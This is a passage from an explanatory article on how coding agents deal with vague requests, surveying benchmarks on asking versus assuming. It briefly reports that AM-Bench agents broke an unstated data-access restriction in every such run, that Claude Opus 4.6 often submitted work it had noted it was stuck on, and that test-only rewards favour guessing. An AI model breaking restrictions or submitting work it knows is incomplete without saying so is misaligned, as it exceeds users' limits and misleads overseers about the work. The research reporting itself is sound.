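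If the agents in *RealSWE* remembered some of the fixes, the study underestimates how much a short request hurts performance on private code. Models also differ in how much they remember, which makes them harder to compare. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models build 186 programs whose originals are public. On 24 to 30 tasks each, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 wrote code that mostly matched the original when compared in runs of 12 tokens (short pieces of code). Eight other models did not do this on any task.

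### Common defaults

When nothing in the project settles a question, the agent does what programmers usually do. Zhu and colleagues measured this by removing all the existing endpoints. All four agents then favored the same option for each of the six choices, such as returning IDs as numbers. A common default is often a sensible guess, since many developers would expect it. Some evaluations, such as *SWE-Clar*, even prompt the coding agent to make a reasonable choice wherever the requirements don't specify one.

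Shared defaults make wrong guesses harder to catch, though. A second agent given the same task would probably make the same assumption, and the code would look normal to a reviewer. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) gives the example of a request to make a database query "fast". A colleague would probably ask how fast and under what workload, while an agent may pick its own standard. Once the code is written, it's hard to tell which assumptions came from the developer and which from the agent.

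### Measuring implicit requirements with SWE-RPG

These experiments each isolate one source of information, while in *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents recover implicit requirements overall. They started with more than 2,000 merged pull requests and kept 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects. Of these tasks, 113 are bug fixes and 50 are new features, and none overlaps with earlier benchmarks of this kind. The requests are the original issues, which average 301 words, so they aren't especially short.

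The researchers interviewed ten experienced engineers at large companies about what they need to know before writing code and which omissions most often cause mistakes. They used the answers to define six categories of implicit requirements. GPT-5.4 then compared each issue with the project and the accepted solution, and wrote questions and answers covering important details that the issue hadn't fully specified. The results went through a second model-based check and a review by two of the researchers. Tasks have an average of 4.53 of these requirements and at most eight.

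| Category | What it concerns | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | what the change should and shouldn't do | 1.21 |
| Interfaces and protocols | how the code exchanges data with other code | 0.99 |
| Technical context | the surrounding system and its limits | 0.72 |
| Business semantics | the meaning of terms and rules in the users' field | 0.60 |
| Data-structure semantics | what particular fields and values mean | 0.54 |
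| Code structure and naming | where code belongs and what to call it | 0.47 |

One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning data. A user complained that importing a TSV file, a table with columns separated by tabs, removed spaces from the beginning and end of values even when the `trimStrings` option was off. The issue didn't mention CSV files, which use commas instead. The implicit requirement is that the fix must change only TSV imports, not CSV imports.

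The agent has to read the importer to learn that the fix should apply only to TSV files, because reproducing the bug would only confirm that the spaces disappear. One component handles both CSV and TSV files, with a separate branch for TSV, and the library that reads TSV files trims spaces by default. The accepted fix adds two settings in that branch to turn the trimming off. An agent that changed whitespace handling for the whole component could fix the reported bug but also alter the data that other users import from CSV files.

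### How the agents did

Zhou and colleagues ran six models in each of three scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), with two runs per task and 5,868 runs in total. The mean resolve rate was 31.5%. The best pairing was Kimi K3 in OpenCode at 49.7%, and the worst was MiniMax M3 in Codex at 17.8%. The model mattered more than the scaffold, with averages ranging from 22.3% to 46.6% across models and from 28.5% to 33.0% across scaffolds. The tests included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra but not stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.

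Each failed run was also labeled with the first stage at which it went wrong. Requirement failures made up 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the pairing, and were the most common kind of failure in most pairings. Coding failures ranged from 7.4% to 37.4% and planning failures from 5.5% to 17.8%. Together, requirement and planning failures accounted for 46.7% of all runs, or about two thirds of failed runs.

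Two pairings that used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had almost the same resolve rate but failed in different ways:

| Share of runs | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 40.5% | 39.3% |
| Failed first on requirements | 26.4% | 40.5% |
| Failed first on coding or checking | 23.9% | 7.4% |
| Failed first on planning or something else | 9.2% | 12.8% |

Although the two agents look equally good by resolve rate, the labels suggest that better recovery of requirements would help most in Claude Code, while Codex also loses many runs to faulty code. But each run gets only one label. If a Claude Code run misunderstood the task and would also have contained a coding error, only the misunderstanding counts. Fixing the requirement failures could therefore uncover coding failures that the table doesn't show.

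Zhou and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of the reference requirements that an agent dealt with at some point in a run. All three scaffolds did best on functional intent. Claude Code's weakest category was code structure, at 54.2%, and Codex covered 42.0% of the requirements about structure and 41.9% of those about data. The agents understood the purpose of a change better than the details of how it had to fit into the project.

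Coverage of the reference plans also fell as the details became finer. Claude Code identified 79.7% of the places to edit, 64.5% of the method and 41.6% of the constraints and checks. Codex identified 65.6%, 49.0% and 37.1%, and OpenCode 43.8%, 31.1% and 24.8%.

OpenCode had by far the lowest coverage of the plans but the highest average resolve rate. This suggests that coverage partly measures how much an agent writes down. An agent can copy a naming convention from a nearby file without mentioning it, as the agents in *Precedent or Intent?* may often have done.

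### How reliable are the failure labels?

A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned the labels. It received the task, the reference requirements and plan, and a record of the run without irrelevant tool output. It looked for the earliest point where the run departed from what the task needed. In the OpenRefine task, an agent that assumed CSV should change too would have failed on requirements. An agent that understood the limit but planned to edit the wrong component would have failed on planning. An agent that chose the right branch but set the wrong option would have failed on coding.

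The judge's label matched the human consensus in 46 of 50 sampled failures, or 92%. With a sample that small, the true rate could be from about 81% to 97%. Its coverage judgments matched people's in 96% of another 50 cases. So the judge seems to apply the categories much as people do, and random errors of this size are unlikely to explain the gap between the two DeepSeek pairings.

Agreement about the labels doesn't show that the agent could have avoided the failure. The reference requirements come partly from the accepted fix and the discussion around it, which the agent never saw. Some requirements may have appeared only in that discussion, so even an excellent engineer couldn't have recovered them from the code. Zhou and colleagues checked that each requirement had supporting evidence, but they didn't have anyone try to recover the requirements from the issue and project alone. Without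 that comparison, it's unclear how many failures came from poor inference and how many from missing information the agent could only have gotten by asking.

The earliest mistake also isn't necessarily the one that made the tests fail. An agent might overlook a naming convention that no test checks and then fail because of an unrelated coding error. To find the cause, someone would have to rerun the agent with the missing requirement supplied and see whether it succeeds. Zhou and colleagues present their labels as a guide to what might be worth improving, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

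### Advice from Anthropic's developers

In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (July 2026), Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team describes two ways a prompt can fail. If it's too specific, Claude follows the instructions even when it would be better to change course. If it's too vague, Claude makes assumptions based on industry best practices, which may not suit the task. Shihipar also mentions things so obvious to users that they would never write them down but would recognize them on sight. The requirement to leave CSV imports alone is probably one of these.

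Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, put more weight on the first problem. At an event reported by the Indian newspaper Mint, he called "way over-specific instructions" a common mistake and said that giving the model a way to verify its work was probably the most important thing people get wrong. Simon Willison, a programmer who interviewed Shihipar and a colleague on stage, passed on a similar tip, which was to let Fable judge for itself when to write tests instead of giving it a rule for each case.

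This advice comes from the experience of people whose company sells the product, but it mostly fits the experiments. Cherny's complaint is about users who dictate the steps. In *RealSWE*, the detail that helped most was the desired behavior, which a user can describe precisely while leaving the method to the agent. The exception is a convention that departs from the existing code. In that case, a written rule worked much better than leaving the agent to judge.

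For gaps that users don't know about, Shihipar suggests asking Claude to look for them before it starts, having it interview the user, or pointing it to existing code that behaves as desired. Shihipar also has Claude keep a file of notes as it works. When an unexpected case forces Claude to depart from the plan, it picks the conservative option and records the choice in the file, so the user can later see which decisions the agent made.

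## When an agent should ask and when it should assume

When an agent can't tell from the code what a user wants, it can ask or make an assumption and carry on. It should ask when the chance that the assumption is wrong, multiplied by the harm a wrong assumption would do, outweighs the disruption of asking.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of building the wrong thing, the rework would take 60 minutes, and a question would take 5 minutes of the user's time. Making the assumption would lead to 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes of rework on average, which is more than 5 minutes, so the agent should ask. The agent should go ahead without asking if the chance of a wrong assumption is below the break-even point of 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%.

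People seem to follow a similar rule. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model based on expected regret, which is the loss someone can expect from acting now instead of with full information. In the example above, it is 18 minutes. In the paper's two experiments, people tended to ask for clarification in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss.

Pu and colleagues give nearly the same rule for agents and list three drawbacks of asking questions. Each question interrupts the user and can hold up the work until an answer arrives, and too many questions make users trust the agent less. A user who is watching the agent may answer in seconds, while one who has gone to lunch may take an hour. *The Silent Guessing Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can answer in Codex's non-interactive mode, which runs in the background, so the agent has to guess whatever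 the request leaves out.

A benchmark can penalize an agent for not asking a question even when guessing is less trouble for the user. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), the request uses the vague word "organize" for a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. CodeLlama 70B sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking, which the benchmark counts as a failure. But if the user can see the result and reverse the order in a few seconds, the guess is less trouble than the question.

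### Exploring first and making changes easy to undo

An agent can often do better by reading the code before deciding whether to ask. Suppose that half the time, the code strongly favors one reading, and the chance of a wrong assumption falls from 30% to 5%. The other half of the time, the agent finds evidence for both readings, and the chance rises to 55%. The expected loss from assuming is 3 minutes in the first case, so the agent should go ahead, and 33 minutes in the second, so it should ask. Under this policy, the user loses an average of 4 minutes, compared with 5 if the agent always asks and 18 if it never does.

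Pu and colleagues' trials give a rough idea of how often exploring is enough. They deleted details from SWE-Bench Pro tasks and had agents attempt each shortened version several times. In a sample of 100 versions, agents reliably worked out the missing detail in 35, so asking about it would have wasted the user's time. They failed every time in 31 and got varying results in the other 34.

The agent can also make a wrong assumption quicker to fix. If it keeps the uncertain choice in a single setting or a separate commit, changing it might take 10 minutes instead of 60. At a 30% chance of being wrong, the expected loss then falls from 18 minutes to 3, and a five-minute question is only worthwhile if the assumption is more likely to be wrong than right. But if an action is hard to undo and a mistake would take ten hours to repair, even a 1% chance of a mistake justifies the question.

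Making a change easy to undo only helps if the user learns about the assumption before building on it. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Claude Code plugin that reviews each finished change and lists the decisions the request left open. On 40 small tasks from six Python projects, the plugin listed 262 decisions, including 116 that were missing from the agent's own report and were found only by the plugin's independent review of the code.

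In one demonstration, the request was to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to the Python library Requests. The agent reported that Brotli would work when available. The plugin's report showed that Brotli needed a newer version of another library than the project required, so some users would get the old behavior without warning. The plugin's report appeared about two minutes after the request, when the developer would still remember the task. Fang and colleagues haven't yet measured whether such reports save developers time.

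### The Ambig-SWE experiments

To follow the decision rule, an agent has to notice that something is missing, ask a question that gets the information, and then use the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested all of this in *Ambig-SWE*, using the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues that GPT-4o had shortened. Six models worked on the issues in the OpenHands scaffold, in three settings:

- Full: the agent gets the original issue and can't ask questions.
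- Hidden: the agent gets the shortened issue and can't ask questions.
- Interaction: the agent gets the shortened issue and can question a simulated user.

A simulated user is a language model that is given the full requirements and answers the agent's questions. Here it was GPT-4o, which had the original issue and the locations of the files to change. It answered only from this information and otherwise replied that it didn't have the answer.

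The shortened issues are probably harder than most vague requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with real issues that human annotators had marked as underspecified. The real ones contained more code snippets, error messages and information about how to reproduce the problem.

In the main experiment, the prompt required agents to ask questions in the Interaction setting, because otherwise they rarely did. Every model then resolved significantly more issues than in the Hidden setting, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its resolve rate on the full issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 reached 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

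These percentages can make the questions look more effective than they were, because the models also resolved some shortened issues without asking. For example, a model might resolve 70% of full issues, 50% of shortened ones, and 62% of shortened ones when it can ask questions. It would reach 89% of its performance on full issues but recover only 60% of the performance it lost when the issues were shortened.

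Some models compensated for missing information in other ways. In the Hidden setting, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code extensively and tried several solutions, which cost so much that the researchers ran it on only 100 issues. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps with what it had learned in training, which may have inflated its score.

### Noticing that something is missing

A separate experiment tested whether agents could tell when to ask. Each agent received either the full or the shortened issue at random, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt said the agent could ask questions if anything was unclear. The moderate prompt told it to check that it had all the information it needed before proceeding, and the strong prompt said asking questions was critical to success.

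Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, then the false-positive and false-negative rates in brackets. A false positive means the agent asked about a full issue, and a false negative means it didn't ask about a shortened one.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% (8%, 44%) | 74% (10%, 42%) | 89% (3%, 18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% (0%, 81%) | 84% (24%, 9%) | 76% (36%, 10%) |
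| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% (0%, 97%) | 57% (2%, 90%) | 63% (6%, 66%) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% (30%, 31%) | 57% (8%, 83%) | 51% (4%, 94%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (46%, 57%) | 47% (95%, 9%) | 52% (93%, 6%) |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% (0%, 100%) | 50% (0%, 100%) | 50% (0%, 100%) |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 89% accuracy under the strong prompt. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so it was right about every full issue and wrong about every shortened one. When encouraged to ask, Llama asked about nearly every issue, whether or not anything was missing, while DeepSeek asked less. Developers therefore can't assume that adding "ask if anything is unclear" to an instruction file will have the same effect on every model.

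The false-negative rates probably overstate how often the agents should have asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, because agents that didn't ask early rarely asked later. But an agent would still count as a false negative if it read the code for ten turns and then asked a good question, or if it correctly worked out the missing detail and didn't need to ask.

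### What the agents asked

To measure how much an agent learned from the simulated user, Vijayvargiya and colleagues represented the meaning of the shortened issue numerically, then did the same for everything the agent knew after the user's answers. A larger distance between the two representations suggests that the agent gained more information.

Qwen 3 Coder gained the most when the prompt forced it to ask questions (0.179), averaging 6.02 questions per issue. Claude Sonnet 4 gained almost as much (0.171) with 4.03 questions. Llama gained the least (0.101). It averaged only 2.61 questions, which tended to be general, such as "Are there any existing workarounds?"

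Both Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there, mostly how the program should behave and how it was failing. DeepSeek and Qwen asked questions immediately, including some that the code could have answered. DeepSeek's questions were often so specific that the user couldn't answer them. Haiku used the same three-question template for every issue.

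Information from the user was only useful if the agent could act on it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 gained almost the same amount (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet resolved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku resolved 26.8%. Qwen sometimes searched the code for a file after the user had told it where the file was.

Knowing which files to change seemed to help most models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5% of the issues where it got this information and 37.9% of the others, while Qwen did slightly worse with it (52.4% compared with 55.4%). The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may also have differed in difficulty. The simulated user was probably more helpful than most real users, who often don't know which file causes a bug and can get tired of questions.

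### Newer models on HiL-Bench

*Ambig-SWE* tested models from 2024 and 2025. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested later ones on 300 tasks, half from SWE-Bench Pro and half asking for an SQL database query. Each task contains three to five blockers, which are gaps the agent can't fill without help. Some are missing values, such as the number of seconds that makes a pit stop "quick" in a racing database. Others are vague wording or contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

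The agents could ask questions through a tool called `ask_human`. A language model checked whether each question targeted one of the blockers. If it did, the tool returned the missing information. Otherwise, it returned "irrelevant question".

Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that reference models passed at most 5% of the time without the tool. They also rejected blockers that an agent could resolve by guessing or searching. Under the decision rule, an agent should therefore almost always ask on this benchmark, so failing to ask is more clearly a mistake than in *Ambig-SWE*.

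In the table, an agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Blockers it asked about | Questions that targeted a blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
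| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fall in pass rates looks so severe partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of asking about each blocker would ask about all four in a task only 13% of the time. The share of blockers the agents asked about better measures how well they notice gaps, and for software tasks it was still low, at 24% to 36%.

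Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns into one score, Ask-F1, by taking their harmonic mean. The score is low if either number is low, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. For example, an agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers scores only 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 57.5% on SQL, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest on software, 41.1%.

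Agents had to start the work to discover most of the gaps. On SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the blockers when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. So exploration can reveal questions an agent needs to ask, as well as make some questions unnecessary.

A model judge then sorted more than 3,600 failures by type. The GPT models mostly acted on mistaken beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more but often failed to act on it. In 45% of its failures in one category, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. On SQL tasks, Gemini asked broad questions that often missed the blockers. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, so these weaknesses may be fixable.

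### Does asking too little explain the failures?

GPT-5.5 also asked few questions when Fang and colleagues tested it on 419 incomplete programming requirements and 80 complete ones, although it could ask up to five about each. About 59% of its questions matched one on the benchmark's list of key questions, but it asked only 15% of those on the list.

Fang and colleagues' method generates many possible questions and two plausible answers to each. It then writes programs for both answers and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. With this method, GPT-5.5 asked more of the key questions (37%), but the share of tasks with incomplete descriptions where its code passed the tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%.

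For most of these tasks, then, the extra questions didn't decide whether the code passed. The model may have guessed the answers correctly, the tests may not have checked them, or the model may have used them badly. So a low share of key questions doesn't prove that an agent should have asked more. *HiL-Bench* gives stronger evidence because its tasks rule out successful guessing.

The scaffold also affects how often agents ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues found that agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of underspecified runs with three scaffolds, and in 26.6% with the fourth, NullClaw. The rate varied more between scaffolds than between models.

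In the same runs, answers to the agents' questions would mostly have helped them finish tasks. When the goal was missing, Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the request omitted a restriction, such as which data the agent wasn't allowed to access, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke a restriction every time. They rarely asked questions in these cases, and answers would have raised the success rate only from zero to 3.2%.

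These agents seem to ask when they can't continue, but much less often when they can continue and might do something the user would object to. This is partly unavoidable, since an agent with no hint of a restriction has little reason to ask about it. Users should therefore state restrictions up front, even if they leave other details to the agent.

### Separating the decision to ask from the coding

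In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster tried to make agents better at noticing missing information by dividing the work between two agents. A single agent has to look for gaps while also trying to finish the code, and may continue without resolving them. In the two-agent design, the main agent explores the project and edits the code, while an intent agent monitors the record of that work for gaps and calls for a question when the user's input is needed.

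Edwards and Schuster tested this scaffold on shortened SWE-bench Verified issues, using OpenHands. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives the resolve rates from the June 2026 revision of their paper:

| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened issue, no questions | 54.8% | not given |
| Shortened issue, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Shortened issue, main agent and intent agent | 69.4% | 69.4% |
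| Full issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 69.4% of the shortened issues with the intent agent, nearly matching its performance on the full issues. A single agent that could ask questions resolved 61.2% of the shortened issues.

It was also good at deciding when not to ask. It asked nothing on 156 of the 500 tasks and resolved 120 of them, compared with 121 when it could not ask. On the other 344 tasks, the published figures imply that asking questions raised its resolve rate from about 44% to 66%.

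The resolve rate doesn't include the time users spend answering questions, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 3.06 questions on each of those 344 tasks, about 1,050 in total, and resolved 74 more of them. That is about 14 questions for each additional success. At five minutes per question, those 14 questions would take about 70 minutes of the user's time, slightly more than the 60 minutes of rework in the earlier example. Users can often answer several related questions at once, so the actual time may be much shorter. Kimi K2.6 asked about 3.6 times as many questions to reach the same resolve rate.

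The intent agent also improved the timing of questions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 42% of its questions early in the work and 43% in the middle. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it might already have built a lot on a wrong assumption.

The method was less successful when Fang and colleagues tested it on their own programming requirements with four other models. Compared with giving the models the option to ask, it raised the average share of key questions the models asked from 19.3% to 23.6%, but lowered the share of their questions that were useful from 41.6% to 33.0%. GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 63.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 56.1% to 55.5%. Each task requires a single program, and the intent agent may help more during long work on a large project, where gaps in the request appear along the way.

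### How often Claude Code asks in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers ordinary use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Across 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often on harder tasks, but the increase was smaller. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic.

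These rates are much higher than those Baumann and colleagues found in *SWE-chat*, where Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in about 4.5%. The 16.4% covers only the most complex tasks, which probably explains some of the difference. The two studies also had different users and may have counted questions differently.

Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping. In 35% of cases, Claude stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information. It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13%. Requests for missing passwords or access made up 12%, and requests for approval 11%.

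Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Claude probably should have asked in some of these cases. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as the planning mode may also affect how often Claude asks.

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a user who is watching can usually correct a wrong assumption before it wastes much work. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users were also more likely to let Claude act without approving each step. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and a wrong assumption early in one of those could waste far more time than asking a question would take.

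Most actions also seem possible to undo. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude classified only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, as irreversible. It based this on the conversation up to each call, with little information about the wider system the agent was part of. An action that is technically reversible can also take hours to undo.

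## Which questions help and how agents learn to ask them

In Edwards and Schuster's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked roughly 14 questions for each additional task it resolved, so most of its questions probably didn't affect the result. A question is wasted if the answer wouldn't change the code or if the user doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured both problems and used the results to train a small model to ask better questions.

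### Which missing information matters

The researchers started with 112 SWE-bench issues that OpenAI's annotators had rated as seriously vague. From the annotators' notes, they defined six categories of missing information: error information, implementation details, software versions and environment, reproduction steps, expected behavior, and external references such as linked documentation. They then had GPT-5 rewrite SWE-bench Verified issues to remove one to three of these categories. An agent built on the open model Seed OSS 36B attempted 700 of the shortened issues without asking questions. It resolved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% with the full text.

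To estimate how much each category contributed to success, they trained statistical models to predict success from the categories present in an issue, then calculated each category's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the change in the prediction when the category is added, averaged over every order of adding the categories. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 20% with neither the error message nor the expected behavior, 50% with only the error message, 30% with only the expected behavior, and 54% with both. The error message adds 30 points if it is added first and 24 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 27 points. The expected behavior adds 10 or 4, so its value is 7.

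Error information had the highest average value in the experiment (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098). Expected behavior ranked fifth of the six categories (0.057). The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is tentative. The averages also ignore the direction of each change, so they measure how strongly a category is associated with the outcome but not whether having that information helps.

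This ranking seems to conflict with *RealSWE*, where the desired behavior mattered most, while reproduction steps and environment information hardly mattered. Kim and colleagues never removed error messages, which they counted as part of the problem statement, so error information could still be the most important category in both experiments. The disagreement about the other categories is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues compared versions of the same task, which provides stronger evidence than fitting a statistical model across different tasks.

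Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that people most often leave out information that matters less, but their paper contradicts itself. Its table lists error information as missing from 65% of the vague issues and expected behavior from 33%, while the text reverses the two figures. If the table is right, people most often omit error information, which is the most important category.

### Which questions users can answer

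GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano then wrote questions about 500 shortened issues, and a model judge compared each question with the full and shortened versions of the issue. The judge labeled a question answerable if only the full issue contained the answer, redundant if the shortened issue already contained it, and unanswerable if neither did.

Answerable questions tended to ask for something small and concrete that the user could see or do, such as their Python version, an error trace, or a ten-line script that shows the problem. Users can't say which Python version would be optimal, and they probably can't describe the order in which the program's internal components run. The differences between answerable and unanswerable questions were statistically significant but small. The standard for answerability is also rough, because a real user could run a command and report output that the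 original issue never contained.

Asking more questions per issue often did not help. As the number rose, the success rate leveled off and a smaller share of the questions was answerable.

### The reward

The researchers turned these findings into a score for a set of questions, with four parts:

- Non-redundancy = 1 − (redundant questions ÷ all questions)
- Diversity = 1 − (similar questions ÷ all questions), where "similar" covers both repeats within the set and stock questions the model also asks about other issues
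- Answerability = answerable questions ÷ all questions
- Relevance = the average weight of the questions' categories, with weights proportional to the Shapley values

The reward is the average of the four parts. If a set of questions scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity, it scores zero on the later parts. Non-redundancy comes first because a question the user has already answered would otherwise score well on answerability.

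Suppose a model asks four distinct questions. The user can answer the two about the error, but not the one about the environment or the one about reproduction steps. With the published weights (0.340 for errors, 0.163 for environment and 0.143 for reproduction), relevance is about 0.25, and the reward is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.69. Without the two unanswerable questions, the reward would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.34) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.84. Every part of the reward is a share or an average, so a weak extra question lowers it. However, the formula doesn't measure how many of the gaps the questions cover.

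### What training achieved

CLARITI is a version of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, trained in two stages. It first learned from 3,000 shortened issues paired with suitable questions, then from reinforcement learning on another 1,000 issues. In the second stage, it wrote eight sets of questions for each issue, a larger model scored them, and training made the sets with above-average scores more likely.

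CLARITI only writes the questions. For the final test, a simulated user used the full issue to answer them, and the same Seed OSS agent as before wrote the code. The 250 test issues came from different projects than the training data.

| Source of the questions | Issues resolved | Questions per issue | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
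| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| No questions, full issue | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI's questions led to about as many resolved issues as GPT-5's (three more), but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered 75% of the performance lost when the issues were shortened.

The models differed mainly in what they asked about. About errors, CLARITI asked 26.4% of its questions and GPT-5 asked 10.2%. For example, when a Sphinx issue described unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing, which few users would know.

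Removing parts of the reward shows that both answerability and relevance mattered. The resolve rate was 32.0% without the relevance part and 24.4% without the answerability part, which is about the same as after the first stage of training alone (24.2%). Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by filling its prompt with useless text. But GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable than those of the model trained without the answerability part, yet they still raised the resolve rate to 29.6%. The number of questions and their subjects probably matter too.

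### Why training on passing tests isn't enough

A simpler approach would be to reward an agent whenever its code passes the tests. But if nobody answers questions during training, as in the standard SWE-bench setting, the agent has an incentive to guess, because asking can't increase its reward and a lucky guess gets the full reward.

Adding a simulated user helps, but test results are still a weak signal of which questions to ask. Suppose a good question raises the chance of passing from 50% to 60%. Then 40% of the runs with the question still fail, and half of the runs without it pass, so it takes many runs to learn that the question helped. If the agent asked three questions, the result doesn't show which one was useful. The tests also don't measure the user's time, so an agent could learn to ask about everything.

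Vijayvargiya and colleagues rejected this approach partly because of the computation required, since the coding agent would have had to work for up to 30 steps to score each set of questions. Their reward avoids this by estimating which questions are likely to help, but the estimates can be no better than the Shapley values and model judgments they are based on.

You can also check whether a question matters by running code, without training a model. Fang and colleagues do this by comparing programs written for two plausible answers to the question. Because a bug in one program could make an irrelevant question look important, their method writes three programs for each answer and counts a difference only if at least two programs in each set agree.

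Across four models, 45% of the questions this method asked matched one on the benchmark's list of key questions, and it asked 38% of the questions on that list. The corresponding figures for Edwards and Schuster's two-agent method were 33% and 24%. Running the programs shows directly whether an answer would change the code, while the Shapley weights give only indirect evidence. But the method doesn't check whether the user knows the answer, and writing and running six versions of a change would take a lot of computation in a large project.

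### What short programming problems can show

*ClarEval* uses 750 short programming problems, each in three vague versions. The first omits the goal, the second omits constraints such as the required sort order, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user gives a prepared answer to each expected question, so agents that ask for the same thing get the same information.

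In this setup, GPT-5 Coder recovered 95% of the missing constraints. It needed an average of only 1.5 turns because it tended to combine its questions into one message. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% in 2.4 turns, often asking about one detail and identifying the next gap only after it got an answer. The turn average counts only the constraints an agent recovered, so CodeLlama 70B looks efficient at 1.6 turns even though it missed more than 60% of the missing constraints.

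Short problems exaggerate how much an agent depends on questions. In *ClarEval*, GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the clear problems but only 8.9% of the vague ones when it had to guess. It solved 6.7% of problems with vague terms, 9.8% of those with missing goals and 10.4% of those with missing constraints. In *RealSWE*, removing details lowered models' resolve rates by only about 14% relative to the original rates. The experiments used different models and removed different details, but one likely reason for the gap is that a short problem has no surrounding project where the agent could find the missing details. *ClarEval* therefore can't test whether an agent knows when to read the code instead of asking.

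The benchmark's results for short and long conversations are also hard to compare. Aider with GPT-5 covered 83% of the key points in its first reply but only 38% in a full conversation. An agent with more turns should be able to cover at least as many points, so the scripted user or the scoring probably explains part of the drop. The researchers conclude instead that short and long conversations require separate skills.

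### Feedback after a first attempt

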